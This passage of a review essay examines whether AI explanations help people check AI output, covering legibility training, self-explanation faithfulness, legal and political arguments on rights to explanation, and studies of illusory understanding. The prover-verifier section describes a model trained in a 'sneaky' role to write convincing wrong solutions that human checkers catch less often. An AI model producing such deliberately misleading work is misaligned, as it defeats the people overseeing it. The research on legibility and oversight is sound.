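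The maze studies don't settle which effect is usually larger, because Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", didn't reveal how accurate the AI was, and gave no feedback during the main part of the study. A highlighted line also isn't persuasive prose. The studies therefore show what happens when c falls and p probably stays about the same, whereas a chatbot's explanation may well change both.

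Readers can also be right to skip a check. If the chatbot gets only one formula in a hundred wrong, checking saves about five seconds on average. Checking would be worthwhile only if a mistake had much worse consequences, for instance if the spreadsheet set people's pay.

### Training models to write solutions that others can check

If the effort of checking is the problem, developers could train models to write explanations that are easier to check. Training that rewards only correct answers can make them harder to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) showed this with grade-school maths problems. As training went on, the model began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, even though the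 model was getting more answers right.

Their remedy was a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns rewards when the verifier accepts its solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

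Contractors judged the helpful solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately than those from early rounds. The training had used no human judgements, so making solutions easier for a small model to check seems to have made them easier for people to check too. The sneaky solutions became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions.

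The training also made the model less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a gap known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a method that avoids most of this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check while keeping the same answer. In Kim and Lee's test, the solver alone got 57.0% of problems right, the translated solutions got 56.9%, and their version of the older method got 22.3%. But they used small, dated models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A translation also explains the subject rather than how the solver reached its answer.

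### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Explanations of a system's own workings need a different test, since the reader wants to know what the system will do next. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers were correct.

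The most encouraging results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other AI models then predicted what each model would answer about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

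(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A predictor that improved from 70% to 79% would score 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that wrote the explanations.

In 5% to 15% of cases, though, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

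Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer. They take this as a sign that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides that other models lack. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%, so most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it.

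In a harder test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) collected odd behaviour from models' replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then trained models to explain behaviour like this. The explanations helped weak AI predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

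They also found no sign of private self-knowledge. When they trained models to predict how such edits would change the models' own behaviour, a different model with the same training data did just as well. The two studies may disagree partly because their tasks differed. A patient's record has about a dozen features, and the model can name any of them, whereas the cause of an odd reply could be anything in a long prompt.

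Training can also reward a model directly for reasoning that makes its behaviour predictable. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with planted hints, like the professor's opinion in the earlier test. The model could keep following the hint as long as it disclosed this in its reasoning trace. Another model's ability to detect the hint's influence improved by 35 points, but the improvement was only 2 points on more general changes to the question. So far, it is much easier to train a model to disclose an influence that researchers have thought of in advance.

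Nearly all of these predictors were AI models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. When people saw GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy of AI judges rose far more, by about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one.

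This is a small study of an old model, and some of the extra confidence might have come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, the result is close to what the false-understanding view predicts. Participants' notes suggest how this could happen. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where a persuasive detail can lead people away from a correct prediction, because the detail doesn't determine the model's next answer.

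How well an explanation predicts a model's later output also depends on the subject. Limpijankit and colleagues had people compare GPT-4 Turbo's explanations with its later output. In news summaries, 81% to 89% of what the explanations led people to expect appeared, but in medical suggestions only 51% to 59% did. Someone who used a medical explanation to guess what the model would advise another patient would often be wrong.

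### When the subject is beyond the reader

The main objection to this view is that checking requires knowledge. Someone who can't solve a problem can sometimes recognise a correct solution, but only if they know what makes a solution correct. Fok and Weld accept this, and think most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation. For example, no explanation can let a judge verify that a defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that haven't happened yet.

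In the formula, this means d is small. If the person with the spreadsheet has only a 0.1 chance of catching a mistake, a check saves 0.2 minutes on average, so it isn't worth doing whether it takes 2 minutes or 1. Readers may also misjudge d. Someone who wrongly believes they would notice a mistake might check, find nothing, and end up more confident than if they had never looked.

The problem could get worse as models improve. In the maths experiments, training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that verification may be impossible for a verifier that is too limited, although they can't rule out that they chose the wrong training settings.

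More recent evidence on this is mixed. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 models and gave small models progressively longer portions of each trace to see how soon they could reach the right answer. The most accurate model ranked eleventh by this measure, but the third most accurate ranked first, and accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation overall (−0.39). Capable models can evidently write traces that weaker ones can use. The measure is also more informative about maths and logic, where it helped predict whether small models could verify a trace, than about factual questions.

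One reply to the objection is that a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power is still very weak, so the gap can be wide before checking fails. Another is that partial checks are useful. Fok and Weld expect that a maze explanation showing 90% of the path would still help, and a patient who can't judge a diagnosis can still check whether the chatbot has their medicines right. A third is that another AI system could rewrite or check the answer, but then the reader has to decide whether to trust that system.

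The last reply is that people don't always need to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They argue that the person should accept the AI's answer when unsure, and that doing so is sensible even when the answer turns out to be wrong. This seems right, but the person is then relying on the AI's track record rather than its explanation. Somebody must also have been able to check enough of the AI's earlier answers to establish that record, and the new question must be similar enough to the old ones for the record to apply.

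## For and against requiring people to understand AI output

If people can sometimes sensibly accept an AI system's answer without checking it, a rule that someone must understand the answer needs a justification. Defenders of comprehension requirements argue that people who don't understand an output can't correct its errors, contest it or answer for it. Critics reply that these requirements make a system look supervised when it isn't. Both sides are mainly concerned with institutions that use AI to make decisions about people, such as courts, welfare offices and banks. But they often have different people in mind when they talk about who must understand, who might be the applicant whose loan the bank refused, the official who signed the refusal, or the public that lets banks work this way.

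### The person affected by the decision

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model that scored teachers, and the city used the scores in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation. The argument has three premises:

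1. People who can't avoid a powerful institution have a strong interest in being able to influence its rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy.
2. They can't do these things without explanations.
3. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

One objection to the second premise is that evidence of unfairness would be enough, even without an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. He never got an explanation, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that Behm's father was a retired lawyer. Most people who learn that an employer rejected them over their credit score won't know that the employer was using the score as a proxy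 for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. They need to know the reason for the rule as well as that it counted against them.

Vredenburgh doesn't think people affected by a software decision need to know how the software works internally. An algorithm that the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when they earned nothing. The algorithm would credit them with $1,000 in every fortnight and might send them a debt notice. Once public campaigns had explained the method, people could correct such mistakes without finding out how the system had processed their own case.

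That worked because the method was simple. The third premise looks much weaker when the method is complex. Developers can train a simpler model to imitate a complex one and then explain the simpler model. But if the two agree in 95 of 100 cases, the explanation fails for the other five, and an applicant can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, note that critics have called such approximations mere after-the-fact rationalisations. Vredenburgh also raises the problem and warns that decision-makers could use a misleading "pseudo-explanation" to create an illusion of understanding.

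Vredenburgh mainly proposes giving people free access to experts. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them they had missed a signature. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could. Vredenburgh would forbid a high-stakes system that distributes harms or entitlements if even experts can't help and people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules.

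This preserves the right, but it also means giving up some systems that may be more accurate than their replacements. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of decision. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) accept in *No right to an explanation* that explanations sometimes matter, but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

Explanations can also make people more dependent on the institution that gives them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection algorithm that tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and they couldn't question whether the change had anything to do with the child's safety. Pamuk is objecting to explanations that list only what a person should change. The objection applies less to Vredenburgh's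 proposal because it also requires institutions to give reasons for their rules, and people can dispute those reasons.

### The public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the individual. In his view, anyone who governs must have the right to do so and must follow proper procedures. His key premise is that no one can meet these conditions in secret, because the public must be able to find out whether they are met. For that, people need to know who made a decision, under what rules and on what evidence. Lazar concludes that those who govern through AI have a duty to explain.

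Lazar illustrates the premise with a town that picks 100 litter constables at random by computer, tells only the constables and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter. The constable cannot prove their authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

The explanation has to produce justified understanding, not just a feeling of understanding. Lazar remarks that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt think they understand American politics. The standard is otherwise fairly modest. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to judge whether the institution is using its power properly, which doesn't require following the mathematics of a neural network. The explanation also doesn't have to reach every citizen. An army, for example, could explain its use of AI to elected representatives behind closed doors.

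A common objection is that accuracy matters more than understanding. Most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual, since researchers can test treatments in randomised trials and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. By contrast, if a judge denies a defendant bail because an algorithm predicts a new arrest, nobody will ever know what the defendant would have done if released.

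The reply works for bail, but less well where people can measure the results. Suppose independent random audits show that a tax office's AI system makes fewer mistakes than its staff did, for rich and poor taxpayers alike. Lazar could still object that a community governs itself less if it doesn't know the reasons for what its government does. Lazar compares this to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. This person seems less in control of their life than someone who makes the same choices for reasons they understand. Evidence about error rates can't refute that argument, though people may disagree about how many extra errors to accept for the sake of self-government.

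Lazar's conclusion is also limited in scope. It requires institutions to make their rules, data and chains of authority open to inspection, but it doesn't imply that a clerk must understand each output before approving it, which is the kind of rule critics attack most.

### The official who approves the output

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Seven of them call for "meaningful" oversight, which Green takes to include understanding how the algorithm reaches its decisions. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require, but that the policies still reassure the public. Governments can therefore adopt systems they should have repaired or rejected, and can blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

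In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the technology. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the chief and the companies were more responsible than the investigators because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

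Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult software that predicts reoffending as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that he would have received the same sentence without the software. But if the software may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the judge's discretion is not the safeguard the court took it to be.

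The most doubtful premise is that people can't oversee these systems. Green cites many studies to support it, including some in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. But explanations reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could check them with little effort. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and says it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design. The evidence supports distrusting untested oversight, but it doesn't show that oversight can't work.

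Green gives telling cases to support the claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, but doesn't compare places that have such rules with places that don't. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that Detroit would have bought the same software anyway.

Part of Green's argument applies even if overseers are excellent. Catching every false match from police facial recognition doesn't answer the objection that police shouldn't scan people's faces at all, and it may make the scanning harder to oppose. Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that their staff can oversee it, and then obtain public approval. This still requires understanding, but it moves much of the burden from the overseer to the agency's leaders and the people who review the justification.

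### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to requiring AI to be explainable simply because it is AI. Robbins would expect a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Whether she needs to explain herself depends on what she did. Likewise, we should ask which decisions need explaining, whether a person or an AI makes them.

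For example, one AI system checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Robbins reports that it was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. A rule that all AI must provide explanations would prohibit this system. But Robbins thinks decisions about loans and prison sentences do need explanations, and would keep opaque machine learning out of them altogether.

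Sorting decisions in this way is difficult because a tool that seems harmless on its own can become dangerous if people rely on it too much. Robbins argues that the cardiac arrest system can't cause harm, since a patient it misses would have been no better off without it. But Robbins acknowledges in a footnote that operators might start to assume a patient's heart is healthy when the system doesn't raise an alert.

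Robbins also argues that explainable machine learning defeats its own purpose:

1. An explanation helps someone control a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable.
2. If they know that, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
3. So they don't need machine learning.

The second step is the weak one, because recognising a good reason is easier than writing a complete rule. A loan officer may know that debt is relevant and height isn't, without knowing how to weigh debt against twenty other facts about an applicant. Machine learning could find good weights, and the officer could still reject a decision based on height. Fok and Weld similarly point out that some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Robbins's own discussion of skin cancer also supports this, since doctors can often recognise a malignant mole but struggle to say exactly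 what one looks like.

### What happens as AI makes fewer mistakes

Critics base their best argument about the future on Green's observation that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, then ask those same people to check the algorithms. The figures below are invented and rest on the assumption that readers who understand the output catch and correct some errors, while other readers catch none.

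| Out of 1,000 answers | Weaker AI system | Stronger AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors that readers catch | One half | One fifth |
| Errors removed | 50 | 2 |
| Errors left | 50 | 8 |
| Checking time per error removed, at 2 minutes an answer | 40 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

Understanding the output lets readers remove 50 of the weaker system's errors but only 2 of the stronger system's 10, because the errors the stronger system still makes are too hard for most readers to catch. Even if readers still caught half, they would remove only 5, because there are fewer errors to catch.

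Readers also reject some right answers. Suppose they replace 1% of right answers with wrong ones. With the weaker system, this adds 9 errors, so the total still falls from 100 to 59. With the stronger system, they add about 10 errors and remove 2, so the total rises from 10 to about 18. They would reduce the stronger system's errors only if they wrongly rejected fewer than about 1 in 500 right answers. A comprehension requirement could therefore make decisions worse even if everyone complied sincerely.

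Defenders can reply that this calculation treats all errors as equal. Suppose eight of the stronger system's ten errors cost $10 each and the other two cost $10,000 each. Readers who catch those two prevent almost all of the damage. This reply works only if readers are good at spotting serious errors, and some of those may be the hardest to see.

Errors can also be systematic, as in the Australian debt notices. If all ten errors come from the same faulty assumption, one reader noticing it may be enough. When ten people each have a one-in-five chance of spotting the fault in their own case, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The institution can then correct all ten cases, and any future ones. This assumes that readers notice the fault independently, but a fluent explanation might mislead them all in the same way. It also assumes that somebody acts on the complaint.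 Vredenburgh accepts that an explanation can't overturn a decision if there is no way to appeal.

Finally, the mistake may lie in the goal rather than the answers. Lazar discusses the software that online platforms use to remove pirated material, which predictably removes too much because the platforms want to avoid legal liability. A filter could meet the company's target in 999 cases out of 1,000 and still, in effect, change copyright law without anyone's permission. Counting wrong answers would never reveal this, because an answer counts as wrong only if it misses the target.

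This last reply is the most persuasive of the three, but it is mostly a reason for the public and the people who choose the system to understand it. A moderator who understands why the filter removed a particular video usually can't change the filter's purpose. Green, who has argued that accurate systems can still be unjust, would agree.

The accuracy of an AI system doesn't determine the accuracy of the final decision. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites an experiment in which recruiters did worse with a more accurate AI system than with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman treats this as a reason to help people check AI output, but a critic could equally treat it as a reason not to rely on them to check it.

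### Common ground and open questions

The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither thinks a signature or a feeling of understanding protects anyone. Vredenburgh and Robbins both exempt low-stakes uses, and both would keep opaque systems out of some serious decisions. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, defends a prima facie duty to make algorithms explicable, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. Lazar, Green and Pamuk all want institutions to justify their systems to the public.

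Buijsman offers a compromise close to Robbins's view. The people responsible must be able to explain the final decision, but they may use opaque AI along the way as long as it doesn't effectively decide for them. For instance, a bank could let such a system flag missing documents but not recommend which applicants to refuse.

Their remaining disagreement is partly about values, since Lazar would want explanations even if they prevented no errors, but much of it is factual. The defenders' case depends on AI-supplied explanations improving what people can do, not just how well they feel they understand. The explanations must also make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, including when the AI system draws on more knowledge than they have. The critics' case depends on organisations often satisfying comprehension requirements without anyone understanding more, and on the requirements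 then making bad systems easier to adopt.

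## Do AI explanations raise the feeling of understanding more than understanding itself?

A good explanation should raise the feeling of understanding, because the reader has learned something. To show that an explanation creates an illusion, an experiment has to measure both how well people think they understand and how well they perform, in people who got the explanation and in people who didn't. Few experiments do this. Several have found that confidence rises while performance barely changes. But in the largest set of experiments, people who learned from AI summaries rated their own learning lower than people who used a search engine did.

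### Searching before chatbots

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on internet search. Half of the participants looked up answers to questions such as why the moon has phases, and the other half received the same information without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. The searchers rated themselves higher. Even searches that turned up nothing helpful raised people's ratings.

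Asking about unrelated topics helped separate confidence from learning. Searchers who read about the moon might rate their understanding of it higher because they had learned something, but that reading wouldn't teach them how glass is made. Still, the difference between the two groups' ratings doesn't show which group was accurate. The searchers may have overrated themselves, or the others may have underrated themselves.

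The act of searching may not be the cause either. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect, then showed people a list of search results with short previews before they read the explanations. Without searching, these people became as confident as those who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews made the explanations feel familiar. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a dissertation with nine experiments, argues more generally that people use cues to infer what they know, so the effect of searching depends on the cues available. A chatbot gives one finished answer instead of a list of previews, so results about search engines may not apply to it.

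### The same text with and without a chatbot

In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work. The researchers had used ChatGPT to write a detailed explanation for each question in advance. One group got these explanations by questioning a customised chatbot, another read them on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group got no explanations. The students used a seven-point scale to rate how good an explanation they could give, wrote the explanation, and then rated what they had written.

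Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among readers and 0.90 points more than in the control group. The chatbot group also wrote shorter explanations than the readers did. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the experiment, reports that the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate, according to human coders and automatic measures of the text.

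This study is the most direct evidence that chatbots widen the gap between how well people feel they understand something and how well they do, because it compared identical texts and tested what people could do afterwards. The usual doubts about falling self-ratings matter less here because all three groups rated themselves twice.

The larger fall in the chatbot users' ratings is harder to interpret. In a hypothetical example, the readers' ratings drop from 5 to 4. If the chatbot users' ratings drop from 5.5 to 4, chatting has inflated their confidence. If they drop from 5 to 3.5, chatting has made their explanations worse without changing their confidence. The chatbot users overrate themselves by more than the readers do in both cases, but inflated confidence calls for a warning, while worse explanations call for more careful reading. The chatbot users' shorter, less accurate explanations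 suggest that poorer learning caused at least part of the larger fall.

The experiment was also small. The standard error of the 0.54 difference was 0.25, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.0.

Unlike the readers, the chatbot group asked questions and received replies, and they knew that the replies came from ChatGPT. Either difference could have mattered. Belief about the source can raise confidence, as Sloman and Rabb found when they told people that scientists understood a made-up phenomenon. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and stayed that way after the AI was removed.

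But knowing that ChatGPT wrote a text shouldn't make anyone worse at explaining zippers, unless it leads them to read less carefully. Interaction could worsen explanations more directly, because people who are thinking about what to type have less attention for the reply, and people who feel they can always ask again have less reason to remember it. The design can't separate the two effects, so the data support only a tentative reading. Interaction seems the more likely cause of the worse explanations, while either could have raised the first ratings.

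### Explanations of how an AI model works

The zipper texts explained a subject, whereas *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations of a system's own workings. Participants, mostly people with little practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders on a fictional loan website. An AI model predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven facts about them. The website coloured a fact red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

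Such an explanation can be right about one applicant and still mislead people about the model. The facts interact, so having three dependants might help a self-employed applicant much less, or even count against them. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk. Participants who drew rules like this from a few cases sometimes missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered.

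Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 107 people online and another 40 in moderated video calls. Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each step.

| Step just completed | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (step not included) |
| Explored the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
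| Took a test of eight questions about the model's predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online group got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Supervised participants lost confidence as soon as they had to write an explanation, while online participants hardly changed their ratings until they saw their results. The online group had also spent 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes for the supervised group. Asking people to explain something may therefore expose an illusion only if they make a serious attempt.

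The study doesn't show how much the explanations taught people, because everyone who took the test had already seen them. The online group's first rise, from 4.33 to 4.75, might also have come from spending more time with the data, since no group looked at the data twice without explanations.

The test may also have required more understanding than people had claimed. Chromik and colleagues told people that a 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others, and a 7 meant understanding the exact effect of each value and how they interact. Six of the eight questions asked people to place an applicant's predicted risk in the correct 20-point band, such as 41% to 60%. Someone who accurately rated themselves at 4 or 5 could easily miss by one band, and the average answer was off by about that much. But online participants tended to lower their ratings even when they got five questions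 right, so they had apparently expected to do better.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, asked whether text written by a language model makes charts like these easier to understand. They showed 128 people seven charts explaining how AI models made predictions, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the texts raised people's average rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains appeared for all seven charts and were largest among people with the least experience of such explanations.

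But the experiment measured only how far people agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works". It didn't test whether they could predict what a model would do or say what a chart meant. Truss and colleagues are open about this and call their measure "perceived understanding". Higher ratings could mean that a text taught people something or only that it reassured them.

The texts probably increased both people's understanding and their trust. One chart marked in yellow the part of a circuit board where a model had detected a fault. The accompanying text explained that the yellow area showed where the model had found something unusual, but not what had caused it or what type of defect it was. Knowing this would help someone on a comprehension test. The same text also reported that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is a reason to trust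 the charts but doesn't explain how the model works.

In the statistical analysis, the rise in self-rated understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point rise in trust. This would be worrying if the feeling of understanding was false, because most of the added trust would depend on it. However, participants gave both ratings at about the same time, so liking the texts might have raised both. Also, 53 of the 128 participants failed at least one of three attention and honesty checks, although a separate analysis of the other 75 supported the same conclusions.

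### Confidence in answers produced with AI

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer. In the first study, 27 master's students solved up to 16 puzzles that involved working out the missing picture in a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the puzzle had influenced a different model.

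| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. Hong and Roth found much the same when people predicted GPT-4's answers.

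Cohen and colleagues also examined cases where a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%. The explanations therefore don't seem to have helped in one situation and hurt in the other, effects that could have cancelled out in the average.

With only 27 students, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The rise in confidence was also small, and the averages combine two very different kinds of explanation, so they don't show that fluent prose was responsible. Some of the rise might come from having longer to think, because the explanation always came last and no group got extra time without one. Students could also have been confident in an answer simply because the AI agreed with it, without feeling that they understood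 the puzzle.

Daniela Fernandes and colleagues studied how people judge their overall performance. In two experiments, 246 and 452 people solved logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. Koch reports that people using a language model scored about 3 points above a reference group in the first experiment, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

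The researchers promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessments, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the work by the Finnish research institute HIIT. Most people still asked ChatGPT only once per question and accepted the reply. Those who knew more about AI overestimated themselves more. People were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*.

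This is good evidence that people misjudged how well they had done, but weaker evidence that they misjudged how much they understood. They were rating a score they had produced with ChatGPT, so they might have been wrong only about how reliable ChatGPT was. If it had answered every question correctly, people who copied its answers and expected a perfect score would have been right without understanding any of the problems. People also tend to overrate themselves without AI, so the 4 points can't all be attributed to ChatGPT. The experiments also didn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's explanations from the effect of its answers. Fernandes and colleagues suggest the illusion of explanatory depth as one of several possible causes.

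In a school experiment with 994 students, which Koch also describes, those who practised with a GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse on a later test without AI. A version designed to protect learning, which made students set out their reasoning before it revealed answers, greatly reduced this harm. A student who used the ordinary chatbot and judged their ability by their practice results would have badly overestimated what they could do alone.

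### When people feel they have learned less

The main evidence against a general rise in confidence comes from *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun. It reports seven experiments in which 10,462 people learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web links and then wrote advice about it. Those who used AI summaries reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in their advice, which had less content and was less original.

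In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know how the writers had done their research found advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web search, according to INFOdocket's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). The difference remained when Melumad and Yun gave both groups of writers the same facts, so it was not only because one group had found better ones. It also remained when the AI summaries included web links. Melumad writes in ScienceAlert that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look further into the sources.

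In these experiments, the AI users felt less knowledgeable than the other participants and also wrote worse advice. They seem to have noticed that they had learned less, which suggests that fluent summaries don't always make people overconfident.

The experiments also have limits. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and that the early experiments asked them to advise an imaginary friend, although the result also held for topics that mattered to them personally. Someone who needs the knowledge might read an AI summary more carefully. Advice is also an indirect test of understanding, because a person can understand a topic well and still write short, dull advice about it, especially if they don't feel invested in the task.

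*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) provides further contrary evidence. In the study, 704 people in five groups, one without AI and four with it, predicted their scores on a final test. On average, every group did better than it had predicted. The group without AI underestimated its score by 0.93 questions, and the group with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The other three groups, whose assistant came with feedback, rewards for effort or both, underestimated theirs by amounts in between.

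The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. A rough calculation suggests that the difference between the group without AI and the group with the ordinary assistant would be barely significant if those two were compared on their own. This is weak evidence, because that difference is the largest among the ten possible pairs. Even if it is real, it means that AI made people less modest, but not overconfident. People in all the groups were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, unlike the ChatGPT users in the LSAT experiments.

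Explanations can even improve people's judgement of their own abilities. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which people became better at deciding what to delegate to an AI system when its explanations showed how its reasoning differed from their own. Such explanations let people compare their reasoning with the system's, which a smooth account of the answer may not.

### Why the results differ

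The results may conflict partly because the researchers asked for ratings at different times. Aslanov and Felmer's students gave their first rating straight after reading, before they had to explain anything. Melumad and Yun's participants judged how much they had learned after writing their advice, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, so anyone who had struggled to write it already knew that. The chatbot users in the zipper experiment also lowered their ratings sharply after writing something. If timing explains the difference, the two results are compatible, and the higher rating is probably closer to everyday life, because most people who ask a chatbot how something works never have to write the explanation themselves.

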